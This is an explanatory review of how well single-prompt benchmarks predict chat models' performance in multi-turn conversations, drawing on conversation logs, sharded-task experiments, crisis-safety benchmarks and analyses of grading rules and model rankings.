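# Single-turn benchmarks and multi-turn use: how well tests on one prompt predict the behaviour of chat models in conversation

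## Benchmarks of single prompts and conversations with real users

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that reply to written messages. Researchers compare them mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Most benchmarks are single-turn evaluations, in which the model receives one complete prompt and a grader scores its one reply. But many people start with a rough request, read the reply, add a detail, object to something and ask again. A multi-turn evaluation grades the model during or after such an exchange. Anyone who chooses a model by its single-turn scores is assuming that they predict how well it will do in conversation.

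A turn, in what follows, is one user message together with the model's reply to it.

### How a chat model takes in a conversation

Each time the user sends a message, the software around a chat model adds it to the end of the conversation history (all earlier user messages and model replies) and passes the whole text to the model. This text gets longer with each message, and the model relies on it instead of remembering the conversation as a person would. The model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

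For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations between the public and OpenAI's models. Every request that reached their server contained the full history of the conversation up to that point. They had to match about 2.7 million separate requests against one another to work out which belonged to the same conversation.

In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a collection of a million conversations, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report an average of 69.5 tokens per user prompt and 214.5 per reply. At those averages, the model writes about three quarters of each completed turn, so much of what it reads in a long chat is its own earlier writing.

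### Why most benchmarks use one prompt

Four well-known benchmarks show the usual pattern. GSM8K consists of elementary maths word problems. In one, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. The model must work out his profit, and the grader checks the number. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. Each describes a Python function and gives a few examples, and the grader runs the model's code against tests. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. AlpacaEval contains open-ended instructions with no single right answer, so a second language model compares the tested model's reply with a reference model's and picks the better one. The score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins.

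Benchmarks use single prompts partly for historical reasons. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier language models such as GPT-2 and T5 handled one task per input, and researchers tested them accordingly. Conversational agents of that period were systems of several modules, and people evaluated them by hand. Fixed prompts are also practical because every model faces the same test, a program can do the grading, and anyone can rerun the test cheaply. In a conversation, somebody has to supply the user's second message, and a sensible one depends on the model's first reply.

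A single-turn score is an average over the fixed prompts. With prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a model $\pi$ and a grading rule $g$,

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the reply that the model generates when its input is $x_i$. The formula describes performance on those $n$ prompts. A user wants to know about performance on the inputs that arise in use, and these may differ.

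A difference between the inputs a model is tested on and the inputs it receives in use is a distribution shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) applies the same idea to training. It uses $P$ for the distribution of prompts before deployment and $Q$ for the distribution afterwards, and estimates the distance between the two. For benchmarks, $P$ is the distribution the test prompts come from. A benchmark score still predicts performance under a shift if the model does equally well on the inputs the benchmark leaves out, so researchers have to measure the size of the error.

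### Why no fixed set of transcripts suits every model

Differences in topic or language between benchmark prompts and real use are fairly easy to deal with, at least in principle, by testing on prompts collected from real users. Conversation adds a difficulty that better sampling cannot remove.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, treat a chatbot as a fixed mapping from conversation histories to replies. The user has a goal that the chatbot can observe only in part, through what the user writes. On this view a conversation is an alternation of user steps and model steps. Let $u_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$, $a_t$ the model's reply, and $h_{t-1}$ the history before turn $t$. If $q$ describes how users write, the probability of a conversation of $T$ turns is

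$$P_\pi(u_1,a_1,\dots,u_T,a_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(u_t \mid h_{t-1})\;\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1},u_t).$$

At the first turn the history is empty, so the first user message depends only on $q$. Fixed prompts work for single-turn tests because every model can fairly receive the same first messages. From the second turn on, the history includes the model's own replies, which affect what the user writes next and form part of the model's next input.

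Now compare two models, A and B, on the same transcript. If users respond in the same way to the same history, the user terms cancel:

$$\frac{P_A}{P_B}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_A(a_t \mid h_{t-1},u_t)}{\pi_B(a_t \mid h_{t-1},u_t)}.$$

Small differences between models' habits compound over a conversation. Suppose a user wants help choosing a laptop, and model A asks a question before recommending anything 90% of the time, while model B does so 10% of the time. Assume for simplicity that the user's answers are fully predictable and that the model faces the same choice between asking and recommending five turns in a row. The probability of a transcript with a question at every turn is then about 59% for A and 0.001% for B. A test built from A's typical transcripts would therefore examine B in situations that B almost never creates.

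Real users sometimes take up directions that the model proposes. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 300 people who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it for research. Users took up a direction the model had proposed in 18.3% of turns. The share of conversations with at least one such turn grew from about 11% to almost 50% over the period of the data, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o. Some of that growth could come from longer conversations, which give users more chances to take up a suggestion, but a change of model still appears to have changed what users typed.

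Test designers have two ways to respond. One is to fix the history anyway. In *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-4 model writes all the earlier replies, and every tested model continues from the same text. This makes the models easier to compare, but the tested model might never have produced that history. When a weaker model wrote the earlier replies, scores changed but the ranking of the models mostly did not, so a fixed transcript can still be good enough for ranking. The other way is to let each model write its own replies and have a person or a user simulator (a language model or script that plays the user) answer them. Each model then helps create the inputs it is tested on, but two models no longer face the same test.

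### How long real conversations are

How much this matters depends on how often people continue after the first reply. In WildChat, which Zhao and colleagues collected between April 2023 and May 2024, about 41% of conversations have more than one turn. The mean is about 2.5 turns, and 3.7% of conversations have more than ten. LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected from April to August 2023, has a mean of 2.0 turns. The median in both datasets is one turn, according to *ShareChat* (2025), which compares several collections.

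Although the typical conversation looks much like a benchmark item on these numbers, about 61% of the model's replies in the public release of WildChat come after at least one earlier turn. The release has 2,639,415 turns in 1,039,785 conversations, and only one turn in each conversation can be the first. In general, if conversations have $m$ turns on average, the share of replies that follow an earlier turn is $1-1/m$. For someone who wants to know how good a typical reply is, this share is more relevant than a count of conversations.

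The table applies the calculation to five sets of logs.

| Collection | Conversations | Mean turns | Replies that follow earlier turns | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | about 50% | Zheng and colleagues |
| WildChat, 2024 release | 1,039,785 | 2.5 | 61% | Zhao and colleagues |
| WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release | 4,743,336 | 1.7 | 40% | Karnam and colleagues |
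| ShareChat, publicly shared chats from five products | 142,808 | 4.6 | 78% | *ShareChat* |
| InVivoGPT, donated ChatGPT histories | 138,231 | 6.0 | 83% | Karnam and colleagues |

Much of the range from 40% to 83% comes from who is in the data. InVivoGPT contains only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Heavy use does not explain the whole difference, though, because Karnam and colleagues picked 300 WildChat users who met the same two conditions, and their conversations averaged only 2.6 turns. The researchers suspect an observer effect, because WildChat users knew in advance that others would read their chats. The platform may also matter, since WildChat ran on a separate free site, while the donated histories come from a product that people return to. Donated conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average from beginning to end, compared with 0.4 hours for those of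 the comparable WildChat users.

Commercial logs fall in between. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports on 4,000 conversations between customers and customer-service agents built on language models. Of these, 24.3% had a single user message. The median number of user messages was three, and the 95th percentile was ten.

*Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) found that 27.7% of the chats collected through ShareGPT, a browser extension for sharing ChatGPT conversations, ended after one exchange. Some ran to more than 700 messages, probably because users kept using the same window after changing the subject. People chose which chats to share, so long and interesting ones are likely to be over-represented. The same caution applies to ShareChat.

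Papers also count turns differently, which adds to the confusion. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait* counts each message as a turn, which doubles the numbers compared with counting a prompt and its reply as one turn. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) does the same, and its average of about 30 messages covers only English WildChat conversations with at least seven messages. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, count only replies that a user answered, which excludes every one-turn conversation and gives a mean of 3.3 for WildChat. None of these choices is wrong for its purpose, but readers need to know how conversations were selected and counted to interpret a figure for their length.

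The public collections also leave many people out. Nearly half of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations were with one model, Vicuna-13B, on a free site where visitors could compare models, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted some of the prompts. The 2024 release of WildChat covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, and in a sample of its English conversations, 61.9% opened with a request for writing help or creative writing. The InVivoGPT donors came from the United States and four European countries, and only four of the 300 were 65 or older. Workplace accounts are largely missing from all of these collections.

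OpenAI could settle much of this question. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a representative sample of consumer conversations, drawn when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted the product, and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the series with messages up to September 2026. Its data dictionary describes 16 files, all of which contain shares of messages or rankings, and none has a column for conversation length. The sample excludes enterprise accounts and users under 18. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* adds that the reported shares shift somewhat when the company samples messages uniformly, which gives longer conversations more weight, instead of choosing one message from each sampled conversation.

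### Incomplete requests and dependent turns

Benchmark writers make their prompts complete, but real requests are often underspecified, meaning that they lack details the model needs to do what the user wants. Herlihy and colleagues describe this in terms of probability, as uncertainty about the user's goal when several goals fit the same words. To estimate how common the problem is, they drew 600 English queries of at least three words from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection of chats, and had a language model sort them into three classes. More than 23% fell into the worst class, where a missing factor is important enough that a good answer is hard to give without it. In one such query, the user asked for places to park near 72nd Street without naming the city.

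This estimate is rough because the sorting model's accuracy was established on synthetic examples and the volunteers who wrote for OpenAssistant are not ordinary customers. Herlihy and colleagues think that novices would leave out more, since many OpenAssistant contributors had experience with prompting. Even so, a share near one in four is far above the zero intended in benchmarks.

Later messages in a conversation can be incomplete on their own because they depend on what came before. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a user asks for a light travel laptop, then adds that it should cost no more than 900 dollars and support Linux well, and finally writes "Not that one. Which is better?" Nobody could answer or grade that last message without the earlier conversation.

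A turn is self-contained if a grader could fairly score the reply $a_t$ after seeing only that turn's message $u_t$, so the grade is a function $g(u_t, a_t)$. It is dependent if the grader also needs the history $h_{t-1}$, which makes the grade $g(h_{t-1}, u_t, a_t)$. A single-turn benchmark can imitate self-contained turns fairly closely, but it can cover dependent turns only if someone first rewrites the message to include what came before.

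Tannenbaum looked for dependence on earlier messages in 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public research collection. All were in English and had at least two user messages. He used keyword rules to detect nine types of content, including budget, location, required features, corrections and comparisons. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of those from PRISM, the last message left out at least one type of content the user had mentioned earlier. Among conversations where the rules detected any such content, the last message included every type detected in only about 26%. Omissions were more common in longer conversations, rising from 36.5% of commercial conversations with two user messages to 72.2% of those with five or more.

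A message that omits an earlier constraint doesn't always depend on it, since a user who has changed the subject may no longer care about the budget. Tannenbaum's narrower measure requires an explicit sign of continuation, comparison or correction, or the omission of a strict constraint such as a price limit. By this measure, 46.3% of the commercial conversations and 33.7% of those in PRISM end on a dependent message. Keyword rules also miss many dependent messages, so a reasonable estimate is that between a third and a half of multi-turn conversations end on one.

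Researchers disagree about what kind of turn a multi-turn benchmark should contain. Graf and colleagues chose self-contained turns. Each of their conversations has up to eight user messages on related topics and ends with an instruction from AlpacaEval, so they can compare the reply with one to the same instruction given alone. Having read real conversations beforehand, they regard this kind of exploration as common. Laban and colleagues call such tests "episodic" and argue that they overestimate what models can do, because the model doesn't have to combine information from different turns. In their own experiments, which spread a single task over several messages, scores fell by 39% on average. Both views have some support in the logs, where people ask strings of separate questions and also build up one request piece by piece. A benchmark with only self-contained turns doesn't test the second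 kind of use.

### What changes between one prompt and a conversation

Five things change, and in ordinary use they tend to change together.

- **Information is spread over messages.** In 32.2% of Tannenbaum's commercial conversations with any detected content, and 24.9% of those from PRISM, no single user message contained all of it.
- **Users revise their requests.** The final message introduced a new sort of content in 17.9% of the commercial conversations and 19.3% of those from PRISM. A transcript alone does not reveal whether the user had held a detail back, learned something from the replies or changed their mind.
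- **The input gets longer.** The model has to find what matters in a growing text, some of it out of date.
- **The model's own earlier text becomes part of the input**, including any mistakes and wrong guesses in it.
- **A person reacts to what the model writes.** *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) identified feedback on the model's replies in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in WildChat and 454 of the first 1,000 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In the larger and more recent sample of Biswas and Lin, users who responded to a checkable claim or recommendation questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time.

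## Telling the effect of extra turns from the difficulty of the task

Models often score lower on multi-turn benchmarks than on single-turn ones. The two kinds of benchmark usually contain different tasks, so the lower scores may be due to harder tasks rather than to the extra turns.

The effect of extra turns is hard to tell from the difficulty of the task in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of its 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Of these, 299 have one user message and 419 have several, nearly always three. Each conversation has weighted criteria, such as recognising the danger or naming a suitable crisis line. Three language models judge whether the tested model's final reply meets each criterion, and the score is the share of the total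 weight that the reply earns. Across 25 models, the average score was 0.742 on the single-turn tasks and 0.685 on the multi-turn tasks.

The researchers name three possible causes, which they cannot separate. The situations in the multi-turn tasks may be harder in any format, and the criteria for them may be harder to meet. The third possibility, and the only one that is an effect of the extra turns, is that the models do worse when they reply after a history they partly wrote themselves.

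A short calculation shows what is missing. Let $A$ be the single-turn tasks and $B$ the multi-turn tasks, and let $P_S$ and $P_M$ be average scores on single prompts and in conversation. Suppose somebody rewrote every task in $B$ as one complete prompt. Then

$$P_M(B)-P_S(A)=\underbrace{[P_M(B)-P_S(B)]}_{\text{effect of turns}}+\underbrace{[P_S(B)-P_S(A)]}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}.$$

DistressBench gives only the left-hand side, which is −0.058 before rounding. The extra turns would explain the whole gap if the rewritten tasks scored 0.742, and none of it if they scored 0.685. A score of 0.65 would mean that conversation had helped.

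Rein and colleagues also tried to look for decline inside the conversations. Three clinicians rated 492 replies one at a time, judging how safe each was and whether they would send it. Their agreement can be expressed as kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was about 0.03 for safety, compared with 0.64 when the same clinicians applied the written criteria to final replies, so the researchers withdrew the measurement. Even reliable ratings might not have settled the matter, since a user's third message can reveal more danger than the first and so be harder to answer well.

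### Matching the information

Most early multi-turn benchmarks have a gap in their design because they were not built around single-prompt versions of the same tasks. One example is MT-Bench (2023), a popular set of multi-turn questions. As Laban and colleagues recount, MT-Bench-101 (2024) then divided conversational skill into finer categories, and MultiChallenge (2025) aimed at more natural conversations. Both have the same gap. MT-Eval (2024) was an early exception that paired multi-turn queries with single-turn versions. The scores first published for all four benchmarks describe models from 2025 or earlier, so they are of little use for choosing a model now.

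Selecting tasks for difficulty can make the comparison harder still. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) generated a large pool of tasks and kept those that were difficult for a panel of models and distinguished well between them. Low scores on it partly reflect this selection, so comparing them with scores on an unfiltered single-turn test would make little sense.

A fair comparison needs the same task in both formats. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, define this formally. Let $I(x)$ be the task-relevant information in a text $x$. A single prompt $q$ and a set of user messages $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are information-equivalent if

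$$I(q)=\bigcup_{i=1}^{N} I(u_i).$$

They also require that no single message contains everything, $I(u_i)\subsetneq I(q)$, so that the model has to combine several. A matched comparison then takes $n$ such pairs and averages the differences in a model's expected score $\bar P$:

$$\Delta(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\bar P(\pi;q_j)-\bar P(\pi;u_{j,1},\dots,u_{j,N_j})\right].$$

Each task is its own control, so its difficulty cancels out. The definition works best when later messages only add information. If a user sets a budget of 900 dollars and later raises it to 1,200, the union of the messages contains both figures, and whoever writes the matching prompt has to specify which one counts.

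Splitting a prompt into messages also changes its wording and may lose information. Researchers therefore add a control, the concatenated condition, in which the model receives all the pieces as a list in one prompt. Laban and colleagues kept a task only if the average score on this list was at least 80% of the score on the original prompt. That still allows for some loss, so the results should include the concatenated scores as well.

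Figures from Chen and colleagues show that rewording a prompt can account for much of the drop that seems to come from extra turns. On a database task, the small model Llama-3.2-3B scored 54.5% with the original prompts, 33.2% with the pieces listed in a single prompt, and 25.3% with the pieces sent one message at a time. The extra turns seem to lower its score by 29 percentage points, but 21 of those points were lost when the pieces were listed in a single prompt. Phi-4, a larger model, lost only 5 points from the rewording and a further 46 from the conversation.

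The choice of baseline can even determine whether conversation appears to help or hurt. Vesessook and Ruangtanusak (2026), in *SCB*, gave spoken maths problems to speech systems. GPT-4o Realtime answered 70.0% correctly when it heard the original problem, 81.6% when it heard the list and 76.6% in conversation. Its score in conversation was therefore 6.6 points higher than with the original problem but 5.0 points lower than with the list. The paper does not report the number of trials behind each percentage, so chance may explain part of these differences.

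A matched comparison measures the total effect of giving a task through conversation, but it does not show whether the loss in performance comes from the scattered information, the longer input or the model's own earlier replies.

### Grading rules and earlier replies

A conversation contains several replies, and the tester has to decide which of them count. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of three independent attempts. It scores 50% if only the final answer counts, but $1-0.5^3=87.5\%$ if any correct answer is enough. A strict safety rule lowers the score instead. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, and one unsafe reply fails the whole conversation, then 34% of four-turn conversations fail. In both cases the score differs from a single-turn score only because of the grading rule, since the replies are as good as they would be in a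 single-turn test.

Laban and colleagues end a conversation as soon as the model gives a correct answer. This rule favours the multi-turn condition, where a model may get several tries, so it cannot explain the large drop they found there. *MT-OSC* (2026) credits a correct answer at any point for some datasets and grades only the final reply for others. It also reports that the rule-based grader in the original maths experiment rejected some correct answers, especially when the number was not at the end of the reply. If models phrase their answers differently in conversation, these grading errors can themselves create a gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores.

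Recording more than one outcome avoids some of these problems. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), the grader records whether the right answer appears, when it first appears, and whether the model still gives it at the end. These records distinguish a model that never finds the answer from one that finds it and later abandons it.

Rein and colleagues tested how their scores changed when they gave credit for a criterion met in any reply instead of grading only the final one. Across 1,500 judgements from 41 multi-turn tasks, the change reversed 202 verdicts (13.5%), 193 of them from "not met" to "met". Agreement with the clinicians fell from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.61, but this is weak evidence about which rule is better because the researchers had told the clinicians to grade the final reply.

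The researchers argue for judging the final reply because a user gets no help from something the model has since dropped. That seems right for a maths answer that the model later replaces with a wrong one, but it is less convincing for a crisis line, which stays on the user's screen. The researchers examined a sample of conversations in which models had recognised the crisis but missed a recommended resource. In 25 of the sample's 120 multi-turn cases, an earlier reply had pointed the user to human help and the final reply had not.

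Some scoring rules also penalise sensible behaviour. The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard uses 800 scripted dialogues to test whether models operate software correctly. In some of them, the user leaves out a necessary value and supplies it in the next message. According to *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026), a model gets no credit for asking about the missing value, and a guess affects the result only if it leaves changes behind. A model can also fail even when it reaches the user's goal, because its steps differ from the reference.

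Scores also depend on who writes the earlier replies. *ComplexIF* (2026) supplies them, so a model's own earlier mistakes can't affect its score. DistressBench has each model write its own replies to fixed user messages, so early failures can affect later replies. Claude Fable 5 sometimes returned an empty reply because of a content filter. After an empty reply, the next one was also empty in 79 of 93 cases, compared with 33 of 2,433 otherwise. The filter may have been reacting to the same subject again, but an empty final reply scores zero whatever the cause.

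Fixed user messages can also stop making sense when a model's replies differ from what the scriptwriter expected. Rein and colleagues checked for this by running 18 tasks on four models and required at least 90% of the transitions to be plausible.

### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same task can go well once and badly the next time. One run per task gives a rough average over a large benchmark but does not show how much a user's luck matters. Laban and colleagues therefore repeat each task $N$ times, with $N=10$ in their main experiment, and compute three quantities from the scores $S=\{S_1,\dots,S_N\}$, which run from 0 to 100:

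$$\bar P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i,\qquad A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

$\bar P$ is a model's average performance, $A$ is its aptitude (the score it reaches in its best runs), and $U$ is its unreliability (the gap in score between its good and bad runs). The researchers compute all three for each task and then average them over tasks.

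Here are ten invented scores for each of two models on the same writing task, sorted from lowest to highest.

| Model | Scores in ten runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 60, 65, 70, 70, 70, 70, 75, 80, 80 | 70 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 20, 20, 50, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90, 100, 100 | 70 | 100 | 80 |

A benchmark that reports only averages would rank the two models equally. B is better for someone who can run the task several times and keep the best result, but A is probably better for someone who gets one attempt and cannot easily check it.

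A fall in the average can also come from lower aptitude or from higher unreliability. In an example from Laban and colleagues, a model given single prompts solves nine of ten tasks in every run and never solves the tenth, so it averages 90%. In conversation it averages 60%. It might solve six tasks every time and the other four never, which lowers aptitude from 90 to 60 and leaves unreliability at zero. Or it might solve each of nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten, which leaves aptitude at 90 and raises unreliability from 0 to 90.

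Aptitude and unreliability are less informative for tasks scored as pass or fail, which make up four of the six in the main experiment. When percentiles are computed in the usual way, a task that a model solves in two to eight of ten runs has a value of 100 on both measures. If the model's chance of success fell from 80% to 20%, neither number would typically change, although users would notice. Average performance therefore has to be reported as well.

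### Whether the ranking survives

Many people use benchmarks only to choose between models. For them, a drop in scores does not matter if it is the same for every model, because the best model on single prompts is then also the best in conversation. Comparing rankings on single prompts with rankings in conversation is therefore a separate test of the shift between the two. Rankings are also less sensitive than scores to unmatched tasks, since extra difficulty that affects all models equally does not change their order.

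In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 715 single messages and 100 four-turn conversations. Both sets cover the same ten areas of risk, including privacy, spending and meeting strangers offline. A language model scored each single reply and each whole conversation from −2 (clearly enables the risk) to +2 (safe and helpful). Nine models scored lower in conversation and four scored higher, including GLM-4-32B, which rose from 0.46 to 1.31. The researchers point out that the two sets contain different items, so these differences do not measure the effect of adding turns.

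To compare the rankings they used Spearman's correlation. If $d_m$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $M$ is the number of models, then, leaving aside a small correction for ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{M(M^2-1)}.$$

The single-message and conversation rankings had a fairly high correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. But GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single messages to first in conversation, DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth, and InternLM2.5-20B fell from first to third.

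Much of the correlation comes from weak models. The same four models rank lowest on both tests, and among the other nine the correlation between the published averages is only about 0.20. Nine models is a small sample, and with 100 conversations some models' scores are too close to rank reliably. Still, on this evidence the single-turn test identified the weakest models well but was a poor guide to choosing among the rest. Some of the difference between the rankings may arise because the two tests use different items, since a model can handle one set of situations better than another for reasons unrelated to the number of turns.

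The spoken maths test avoids that difficulty by using the same problems throughout. Vesessook and Ruangtanusak conclude that single-turn rankings do not carry over, because a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash led with the original prompts at 85.0% but scored only 55.0% in conversation, well behind GPT-4o Realtime. However, their four commercial systems rank in the same order in the concatenated condition as in conversation. For those four, the wording of the single prompt changed the ranking more than the turns did. Their fifth system, an in-house pipeline that summarises the history at each turn, does not fit this pattern, because it scored 77.5% in every condition, which put it fourth in the concatenated condition and first in conversation.

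## One task spread over several messages

Laban and colleagues found the 39% loss in one kind of conversation, where the user has a complete task in mind from the start and reveals it one detail at a time without changing it. Several later studies reuse this method, so their results can be compared with the original ones.

### From one prompt to a conversation

Sharding means splitting one complete instruction into small pieces, which a simulated user reveals one message at a time. For example, the original house-flipping problem from GSM8K gives all the facts in one paragraph, while the sharded version has five pieces.

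1. The user's friend Josh has sold his home, and the user wants to know his profit.
2. Josh bought it for $80,000.
3. He spent $50,000 on repairs.
4. The value of the house increased by 150%.
5. That is all the user knows, so what is the profit?

The first message doesn't give enough information to calculate the profit, so a sensible reply would ask for the prices. By the third message, it is clear that Josh spent $130,000 in total, but not what the house was worth afterwards. The fourth message gives the rise in value as 150%. On $80,000 that is $120,000, so the house is now worth $200,000 and the profit is $70,000. The fifth message adds no figures and gives the model another chance to answer.

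The model's own replies can lead it to make mistakes later. If it answered the third message with a running total of $130,000, it may apply the 150% to that figure and calculate a profit of $195,000.

Laban and colleagues gave each task to the models in three ways. The full condition used the original prompt, the concatenated condition listed all the pieces of the task in one prompt, and the sharded condition gave one piece per message.

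A language model did most of the splitting. It first marked the separate units of information in each instruction, and the researchers dropped any instruction with fewer than three. The model then rewrote each unit as something a user might type. The first piece had to state the general aim, and the others had to make sense in any order. An automatic check then ran the original prompt, the list of pieces and the shuffled list ten times each. Both lists had to meet the 80% threshold mentioned earlier. Finally, two of the researchers reviewed every remaining instruction by hand and edited, merged or rejected pieces. Preparing 100 instructions took about three hours of manual work.

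A small model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has the whole instruction and the conversation so far, and picks the piece that best fits the tested model's last reply. If the tested model asks what Josh paid, for example, the simulated user can answer with the price. Its prompt describes a lazy person in a hurry who reveals at most one piece per message, never asks questions, and says something like "I don't know" when asked about anything the pieces do not cover. The tested model receives no warning that the task will arrive in parts.

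GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of seven types: an answer attempt, a single clarifying question, several questions, a general discussion, a set of conditional answers, a refusal or an empty reply. If the reply is an answer attempt, GPT-4o-mini copies out the answer, such as a number or a program, to be scored with the original benchmark's grading method. The conversation ends when the tested model answers correctly or no pieces are left, and its best attempt counts.

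GPT-4o-mini made some errors in all three of its uses. It revealed exactly one complete piece in about 96% of the user messages the researchers inspected, and it identified the type of reply correctly about 95% of the time. Many of these errors did not affect the outcome, and the researchers judged about 98% of the inspected conversations valid. The remaining errors are far too few to explain a drop of 39%.

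### How large the loss was

The experiment used 627 instructions for six tasks. Four have answers that are either right or wrong: writing Python functions (code), writing database queries (database), calling software tools (actions) and solving maths problems. In the other two, the model writes a caption for a table (data-to-text) or a summary, with citations, of about 20 documents, and updates its text after every message. These two receive scores from 0 to 100. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each condition, which came to more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

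Scores in the sharded condition were 39% lower on average than in the full condition. Scores in the concatenated condition were 95.1% of those in the full condition, so the rewording explains only a small part of the loss.

The 39% is an average of ratios, and it is easy to misread. The row for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shows how it comes about.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Sharded as a share of full |
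|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 75.2% |
| Database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 49.5% |
| Actions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 66.4% |
| Data-to-text | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 52.4% |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 77.1% |
| Summary | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50.2% |
| Average | 76.2 | 74.1 | 49.0 | 61.8% |

Laban and colleagues divide the sharded score by the full score for each task and then average the six results. For GPT-4.1 this gives 61.8%, a relative drop of 38.2%. The average score itself fell by 27 percentage points, from 76.2 to 49.0, and dividing those two averages gives a relative drop of 35.7%. The first method gives every task's relative drop the same weight. Scores on summaries and database queries both roughly halved, so the 13-point loss on summaries counts about as much as the 47-point loss on database queries.

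The published ratios, averaged by task, show that the 15 models lost about 29% on code, 30% on table captions, 31% on maths, 40% on summaries, 44% on actions and 59% on database queries. Two models could not take in the long documents for the summary task, which leaves 88 combinations of model and task. The sharded score was lower than the full score in 87 of them. The exception was Cohere's Command-A, which scored 27.7 on table captions with the full prompt and 27.9 in conversation.

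The order of the models changed much less than their scores did. On the five tasks that all 15 models completed, the Spearman correlation between their average ranks in the full and sharded conditions is 0.90. Among the ten models that did best with full prompts, it is still 0.66. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest full-prompt average but came third in conversation, about four points behind GPT-4.1. Results on single tasks were less predictable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Command-A both scored about 98 on the actions task with the full prompt, but in conversation Gemini fell to 36.3 and Command-A only to 72.0.

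Stronger and weaker models lost about the same share of their scores. Models that reason at length before they answer did no better, with o3 keeping 64.1% of its full score and DeepSeek-R1 keeping 60.8%.

Across repeated runs, scores fell much more in bad runs than in the best ones. Averaged over the 15 models, aptitude (the score in a model's best runs) fell from about 76 to 65, a relative drop of 15%. Unreliability, the gap between the best and bad runs, rose from about 24 to 50, an increase of 112%. The score in a bad run, which is aptitude minus unreliability, fell from about 53 to 15.

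Laban and colleagues conclude that conversation mainly makes models less reliable and has little effect on their underlying ability. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, however, a model gets nearly the same aptitude score whether it succeeds occasionally or every time, so a small drop in aptitude shows only that the models could still solve most of the tasks some of the time.

### Why models go wrong

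One of the recorded conversations, with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, shows how an early guess can lead to a wrong answer in a simple calculation. Andrew has made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. A normal roll has 600 calories, a normal muffin has 450, and each mini version has a third as many. The total is therefore 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000 calories.

In the first message, the user asked only for the total calories of Andrew's pastries. Llama invented four pastries, including a chocolate croissant, and estimated the calories in each. When the user mentioned the cinnamon rolls and then the muffins, the model added them as a fifth and sixth type, guessing 85 calories per roll and 120 per muffin. In the fourth message, the user explained that mini pastries have a third of the usual calories, and the model applied this rule to the invented croissant. It then correctly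 calculated 40,000 calories for the rolls and, after the last message, 45,000 for the muffins. It never added the two, and the grader recorded a final answer of 45,000.

Laban and colleagues propose four causes for failures of this kind.

Every model scored higher when its first attempt at an answer came late in the conversation than when it came very early. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The researchers could study this only on code and maths, because on the other tasks the models nearly always attempted an answer at once. The likely explanation is that an early answer contains guesses that later conflict with what the user says. But the test may exaggerate the difference, because a correct answer ends the conversation. If the fifths refer to the turns that took place, a correct first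 attempt always falls in the last one.

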